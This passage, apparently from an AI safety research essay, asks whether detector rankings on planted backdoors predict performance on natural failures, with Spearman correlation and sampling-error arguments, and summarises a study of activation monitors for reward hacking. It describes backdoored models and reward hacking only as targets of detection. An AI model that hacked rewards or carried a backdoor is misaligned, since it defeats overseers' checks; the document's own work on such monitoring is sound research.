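The detectors rank in the same order in every column, so the planted test would be valid for choosing between them. An evaluator who chose detector A for its backdoor score would have made the best choice for both natural failures. But the test would not be valid for predicting how many failures a detector would catch. Detector A's recall is 98% on the backdoors, 45% on one natural failure and 11% on the other, so no single correction to the backdoor score would predict both natural results.

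The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i \Delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of detectors and $\Delta_i$ is the difference between detector $i$'s two ranks. The correlation is 1 in the example. If A instead came last on natural failures and the other four kept their order, the squared differences would sum to 20 and the correlation would be 0. The planted test would still put the other four in the correct order, but the detector it ranked first would be the worst on natural failures. Evaluators should therefore report which detectors changed places as well as the correlation.

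With only a few detectors and a few failures, rankings can also agree or disagree by chance. Two unrelated rankings of three detectors have a one in six chance of being identical, compared with one in 120 for five detectors. With 50 natural failures, the standard error of detector B's 37% recall is about 7 percentage points, roughly the gap between neighbouring detectors in that column. Several detectors that use the same activations would add little evidence, since they would tend to succeed and fail together.

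*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) covers part of this design. It fine-tuned three open models on mixtures of ordinary instructions and examples of reward hacking, built a monitor using only models trained on 0% or 100% reward hacking, and tested it on models trained on 5%, 10%, 50% and 90%. Testing whether the monitor transfers to new models is more demanding than reusing the ones it was built on. But the bad behaviour in every model came from the same set of examples, and the monitor learned from labelled models, which an anomaly detector does not have.

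Keenan and colleagues applied one approach to backdoors, adversarial images and unfamiliar images, but compared it with different detectors on the backdoors than on the unfamiliar images. Their results therefore can't show whether detectors rank in the same order on each kind of test. Running the same detectors on all three would be an easy first step, because researchers already have the labels.
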